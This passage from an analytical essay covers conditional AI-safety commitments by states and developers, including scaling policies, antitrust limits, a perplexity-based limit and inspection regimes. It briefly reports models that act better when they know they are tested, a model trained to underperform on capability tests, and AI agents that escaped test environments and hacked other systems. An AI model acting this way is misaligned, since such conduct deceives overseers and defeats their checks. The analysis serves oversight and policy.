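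The latest American and Chinese understanding avoids these problems by not mentioning verification. In November 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An outsider would find compliance as hard to check as human control over a drone strike.

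### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

A rival might hold back from sabotage if it believed the leading state's promise not to use AI to threaten the rival's survival. Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust such a promise. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might make its promise believable and conclude that this would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless.

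They describe two main obstacles. The first is that AI could make the United States so much more powerful that its present behaviour would be a poor guide to how it would act, and penalties that seem large today might come to seem trivial. The second is that the United States' intentions could change, because new leaders might take office or current ones might grow more ambitious.

These obstacles undermine the usual ways of making a promise believable. Rivals would learn little from seeing a government spend money it cannot recover, as Norland did by building up its navy. An aggressive government would be at least as willing to spend the money as a restrained one, since avoiding an attack now would let it dominate everyone later.

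Tying hands works somewhat better, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments might no longer have the power to punish the United States. Patell and Guest therefore also consider putting valuable assets in escrow, which the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. This would be hard to arrange, because the assets would have to be worth more than dominating the world.

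The strongest assurance would make domination impossible. Developers could try to build AI that refuses to help attack another country's sovereignty, whoever asks. But they cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can easily undo its training to refuse. Rivals would also want proof that no secret model existed. Even a model that refused might help invent something people could later use as a weapon, or help build a successor that did not refuse. A guarantee that lasted through every later generation of AI could itself be dangerous, because any mistake the developers had made in it would be hard to correct.

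Assurances are more likely to prevent an attack if the rival is uncertain, as it probably would be. In the earlier example of preventive war, a state gained by attacking once it put the danger above 30%. Suppose China has the same threshold and thinks there is a 70% chance that AI can give a state decisive power, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it against China. The overall chance is about 34%, so China attacks. If American assurances lowered the chance of hostile use to 60%, the overall chance would be about 25%, and China would hold back. If China were certain of the first two points, the assurances would have to lower the chance of hostile use below 30%.

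Patell and Guest recommend combining several modest measures, starting with diplomacy and written principles directing AI systems to respect other states' sovereignty. They think government measures matter even though companies build the leading models, because foreign governments may not distinguish the companies from the state. For example, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power.

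American policy currently provides little of this reassurance. Bessent said in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had just tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States intends to stay ahead whatever China does.

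### The shrinking chance to impose limits

Some of these options may not last. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. The regime Barnett considers would ban training above a threshold of computing power, gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the threshold less effective.

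Barnett identifies fifteen ways governments could lose this option, and considers some far harder to reverse than others. Leaders who refuse inspections or will not enforce an agreement can change their minds. Recovering control of chips that had spread to thousands of small owners would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible. But researchers cannot unlearn a better algorithm, and a government could hardly recall a dangerous model once someone had released its weights. A government could therefore add a threat of retaliation later, but it might permanently lose the ability to see the AI projects it was threatening.

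Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model would be the first that governments had to contain. Barnett concludes that governments should act early and recommends fairly cheap steps, such as tracking existing chips, building location reporting into new ones, keeping chipmaking equipment in few countries and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities. These steps would not commit anyone to halting AI, and they would be worthwhile even for a government that thinks a halt unlikely. Their value does depend on computing power remaining important to AI progress.

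Some current policies could make inspection harder. According to Bessent, China is ordering few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own. If it succeeds, more factories will make advanced chips, and inspectors will have more places to watch.

A shrinking chance to impose limits also creates a risk of early attack, which Barnett does not develop. A government that expects to lose the ability to stop a rival's AI project has a reason to attack while it still can, even if it is unsure that the project is a threat. Chip tracking would reduce this pressure if both sides accepted it, because each could wait for better evidence. If only one side could track the other's chips, that side would mainly gain a better list of targets.

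## AI developers' promises to restrain themselves if others do

Private companies own most of the AI projects that a rival state might want to sabotage, and some of these companies have promised to limit what they build or release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards it would then need. All three have made some of those safeguards depend on what their rivals do. These are conditional commitments, like Russia's promise not to deploy missiles first.

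### What the policies promise

Anthropic's promise was at first almost unconditional. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the September 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. A footnote in the October 2024 version weakened this promise by stating that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

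In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, makes three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay its work until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
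- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own work until it does.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these promises clearly applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous case. Under its policy, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

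A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes that AI has doubled the rate of AI progress or expects it to. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. So whether the first two promises bind it now probably depends on its rivals.

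OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 says that the company will not deploy a model whose abilities reach a threshold called High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, admit the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains more broadly that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it is vague about how much assurance OpenAI needs before proceeding.

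The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is less specific. It says its measures will protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection, and that the company's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. In July 2026 the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a proposal for regulation. By then, the heads of all three companies had called for regulation in writing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

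The wording of these clauses matters most when a company is unsure how careful its rivals are, which is usually the case. Suppose both companies see a 70% chance that a rival's safeguards are adequate, and want to be 90% sure before they act. Anthropic's second promise does not bind it yet, because it cannot be 90% sure that the rival is careful, while OpenAI must keep its safeguards because it cannot be 90% sure that the rival is careless. OpenAI's wording is better for safety in this respect, although OpenAI itself decides when it has enough confirmation.

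### Why matching a careless rival adds to the danger

A state can respond to a forbidden deployment with sanctions, sabotage or, at the extreme, missiles. A company cannot legally break into a rival's data centre, but it can compete, so it would mainly punish a rival that drops a safeguard by dropping the same one and winning back the customers it has lost.

When an AI developer matches a rival's carelessness, it endangers everybody, and the rival hardly more than anyone else, whereas NATO matched the Soviet SS-20s with missiles aimed at the Soviet Union. Suppose five developers use a safeguard, and each would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe by dropping it. The chance is 1% if one developer drops it, and almost 5% if the other four follow. Each of those four could say that its own share made little difference, and so might satisfy OpenAI's condition about not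 meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

Matching is also a weak penalty. The first developer to drop a safeguard loses its head start when the others follow, but it ends up level with them, and they all save the cost of the safeguard. If the first developer would rather everybody dropped the safeguard than nobody, as in the game called Deadlock, a threat to match will encourage the developer to drop it.

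The longer a rival can hide a breach, the less it is deterred by a threat to respond in kind. Developers release new models every few months, so a rival may get a generation ahead before anyone notices.

Anthropic defends its change of policy by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether this justifies continuing depends on how much that research helps. Suppose four careless rivals each add one percentage point of risk, and Anthropic would add another point by continuing without strong protections. If its research cut each rival's contribution to 0.8 points, continuing would remove 0.8 points and add 1, so pausing would be slightly safer. If the research cut each contribution to 0.7 points, continuing would remove 1.2 points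 and add 1, so continuing would be slightly safer. Nobody knows the real numbers. Every developer can make the same argument, and each has a commercial reason to believe it.

### Publicity, staff and contracts

A better penalty would hurt the careless developer without adding to the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks market forces already provide one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits who were attracted by a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits had done this. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

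The mechanism is plausible, since a few hundred researchers can matter a great deal to a developer, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own account. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic sets its example by being among the leaders, which encourages others to race. Recruits can respond only to what they can see, such as a published risk report, so a developer will not lose candidates by secretly skipping a test.

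*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 current employees of leading AI developers, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the view behind such appeals, that progress may soon warrant a slowdown but no company can realistically slow down alone.

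Some employees resign in protest. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff at the leading companies to leave as well. When an employee resigns, the company loses expertise and gets bad publicity. But it also loses someone who might have noticed the next breach, and the people who stay will tend to be more comfortable with the risks. A credible threat by many employees to resign if the company took a specific action would probably restrain it more than a series of individual resignations.

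Developers could also sign a contract and each leave a deposit with a neutral party, which would hand over a developer's deposit if an arbitrator found that it had broken the contract. Suppose breaking the agreed limit would earn a developer $10 billion, and inspectors would catch 80% of breaches but wrongly accuse 5% of honest developers. If the arbitrator always followed the inspectors, the condition for a single decision would require a deposit of more than $10 billion ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or about $13.3 billion. Handing over the deposit would not add to the danger and would cost the other developers nothing, so the threat to do it would be far more credible than a threat to close a port.

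American courts might refuse to enforce such a contract. They generally reject a penalty much larger than the loss the other parties could reasonably have expected, and most of the harm from a reckless AI system would fall on the public rather than on those parties. They would also ask whether the contract was legal.

### The antitrust obstacle

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to release its products more slowly, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with its rivals to do the same. Safety is not always a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, and rejected its argument that bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Courts do accept many joint technical standards, so an agreement on how to test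 models would carry less legal risk than an agreement on when to release them.

Under antitrust law, conditional promises fall between independent decisions and agreements. A developer that says "We will slow down if you do" is telling its rivals exactly what to do in return, and regulators have sometimes treated such public statements as invitations to collude. A clear trigger makes a retaliation commitment more effective, but here it also makes the promise look more like an illegal agreement.

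Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Such support is weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when the companies keep releasing models, but a lawsuit can discourage companies from discussing a slowdown even if it fails.

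Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow discussions about safety. In an essay summarized in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver. Both can be right, since the companies can share research on safeguards now but may need legal protection before they agree on a date or a limit.

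In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests, but perhaps not for a contract with a $13 billion deposit, because private plaintiffs can sue even when the government has no objection.

Altman says the companies agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to establish standards and best practices, in a statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This encouragement from the White House should make a joint standard easier to defend, but it does not change the law.

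### A limit measured by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared limit. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining. They then improve it by other methods, most importantly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggested using perplexity to measure progress in pretraining.

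A pretrained model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability p to the token that comes next. Its log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −log p over the passage, so a lower figure means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the correct token a 50% chance every time would score 0.69.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some concrete milestone. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on text from OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

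Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could move as safety techniques and human abilities improved, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman complained of making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies kept comparable standards. They wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

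The proposal begins to define a trigger but has little else that a commitment needs. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders cannot verify even the published figures because they do not have the internal code. The proposal also names no penalty for a developer that crosses the limit.

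Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He then argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家) report the figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.

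| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as each other but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These figures are convincing evidence against a limit based only on loss. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements, and Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses gains made after pretraining. The figures also mostly cover an earlier period. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but has improved rapidly since GPT-5.3. Loss may therefore reflect more of OpenAI's progress now than it did when o3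 appeared.

Kaplan also worries that developers might respond to a limit by building smaller pretrained models and relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In recent tests by Anthropic, its larger models scored lower for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so the trend may partly reflect models behaving better when observed.

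A developer could also cheat on the measurement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing Z, however capable it is, because −log 0 is infinite. Auditors would notice that at once, but they might miss a subtler version. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.70. If the developer trained it to give one-in-a-million odds to tokens that make up 1% of the test text, its measured loss would rise to about 0.83, above a minimum permitted loss of 0.75.

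Auditors could guard against this by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining a model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. But Larsen and colleagues add that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A developer might have good reasons to divide text into tokens differently, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could alter the score.

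Larsen and colleagues also warn that researchers would keep finding better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. Someone could steal or leak these methods, and a developer that broke the agreement could use all of them at once. In the repeated game, the temptation T would rise for as long as the limit lasted, while everything that offset it stayed the same. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. They still think the simple proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would gain time and give developers a standard to improve.

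### Two developers under one limit

A developer could defeat such a limit without cheating. In an invented example, two developers, Alder and Birch, each have a model with a loss of 0.76 and a capability score of 150. They agree not to train any model with a loss below 0.75, and each promises to keep to this as long as the other does. Both then train a model with a loss of exactly 0.75, which raises their scores to 152.

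Alder moves its researchers to work on monitoring. Birch moves its researchers to reinforcement learning, which raises its model's score by three points a month without changing the pretrained model's loss. After six months, Alder's model still scores 152 and Birch's scores 170, a gap nearly as large as the one between GPT-4o and o3. An auditor who measures both pretrained models finds a loss of 0.75 in each and reports that both companies have complied.

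Birch has broken no promise, so Alder has no grounds for ending its own restraint. Alder falls further behind every month it continues, but if it stops, Birch can accuse it of cheating. A larger penalty would not help, because the auditor is no more likely to accuse Birch than Alder, so d equals f.

Suppose they add a second limit, a score of 160 on tests of the finished model's capability. Birch now has to stop in the third month. But it could train its model to do badly on the tests, or stop measuring the model and keep using it internally, so auditors need more access to enforce the second limit than the first. The second limit also requires tests that remain useful as models improve, whereas measuring loss requires only a suitable text.

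Kaplan's alternative would combine a capability index with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have auditors work inside each company, and he supports a waiting period before developers use a new model to build its successor. This combination would be harder to get around than a limit on loss alone, but each extra measure gives the companies something else to dispute. Perplexity seems most useful as one of several triggers, with an inspector who can investigate when one figure moves and the others do not.

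### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's own recent restraint shows why an inspector is needed. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

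One reason to believe Anthropic, according to the same article, is that it had already described a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law thus gives investors some protection against false claims of restraint. It does not require a company to stay restrained, and Anthropic warned in the documents that safety measures could reduce its revenue. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) also reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay and will make up part of the lost time.

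The most thorough outside check so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

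METR's estimate is close to the doubling that Anthropic's policy uses as a threshold, yet Anthropic said five days later that it had met the threshold based on what it expected, not what it had observed. Both statements can be true, because METR measured well-specified tasks, on which progress may be fastest, while the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole. Still, a company that judges whether it has met its own threshold can choose a broader or narrower measure, and an outside estimate lets others see that choice.

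Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. States face the same trade-off between transparency and security when they refuse inspectors to protect military secrets. A rival deciding whether to maintain its own restraint cannot repeat METR's analysis, so it has to trust the conclusion. That may be enough, since Norland could use an inspector's verdict on Vesk without seeing the inspector's notes. But it requires an inspector whom every company trusts and who can come back regularly.

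Amodei wants such inspectors to work inside every leading company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting them, and Anthropic has begun to do so. Mowshowitz praises the commitment but reports that neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

People without inside access can badly misjudge how much computation a developer uses in training. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, far less than outsiders had estimated. Someone counting Anthropic's chips would have learned only how much training it could do.

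Earlier voluntary promises have an uneven record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores reflect what the companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored badly. They are therefore better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether companies keep their promises than that companies break them. A rival deciding whether to continue restraining itself has the same difficulty.

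### Inspectors and penalties from governments

Amodei concludes that voluntary measures will not be enough. UA.News quotes him as saying that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law". He proposes that American law require risk assessments, independent testing and inspectors inside companies. Developers would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further and wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Unlike a conditional promise, a law would also bind careless rivals, and it would penalize violators without other developers dropping their own restraint and adding to the danger.

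As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in how much of the missing machinery they would supply:

| Proposal | What it would add | Main gap |
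|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | A regulator that can evaluate and block models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | The requirement concerns release, while companies also use models internally |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended harm to others, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

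The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing both an inspector and a penalty. Its evaluators could examine reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so they might notice what Birch was doing. But eighteen months is a long time in an industry where Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would remove the need to match rivals, but the government would still need much the same inspectors to determine which models were too powerful.

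Existing laws show how companies might adapt. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply, alongside its own policy, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will submit one version for the law and keep another "for real". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the EU's AI Act, while the company's voluntary policy sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. Having two documents is reasonable if the voluntary one is stricter, but a regulator can enforce only the one written for the law. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so many of Anthropic's 2026 models may fall below its threshold. Its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the value of a lead in AI.

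The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €50 billion and would gain €5 billion by dropping a safeguard. The largest possible fine, €1.5 billion, would not deter it even if the fine were certain. Losing access to the European market would deter it if it earned €8 billion a year there. But European governments and businesses would also lose the model, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate, much as Norland's manufacturers would have pressed to reopen its ports.

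The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model on the European market but might have no power over a more capable one that a company was still testing or using to build the next model.

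Neither American nor European law would fully replace the companies' conditional promises. The Commission can enforce only the AI Act's own requirements, so it could not punish OpenAI merely for crossing a perplexity limit that OpenAI had agreed with Anthropic. The United States and the EU could both refuse to let a Chinese developer sell in their markets, but American inspectors could not enter laboratories in Beijing as they could in California. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly for this reason, and wants to slow China by restricting its access to chips while the American and Chinese governments discuss safety.
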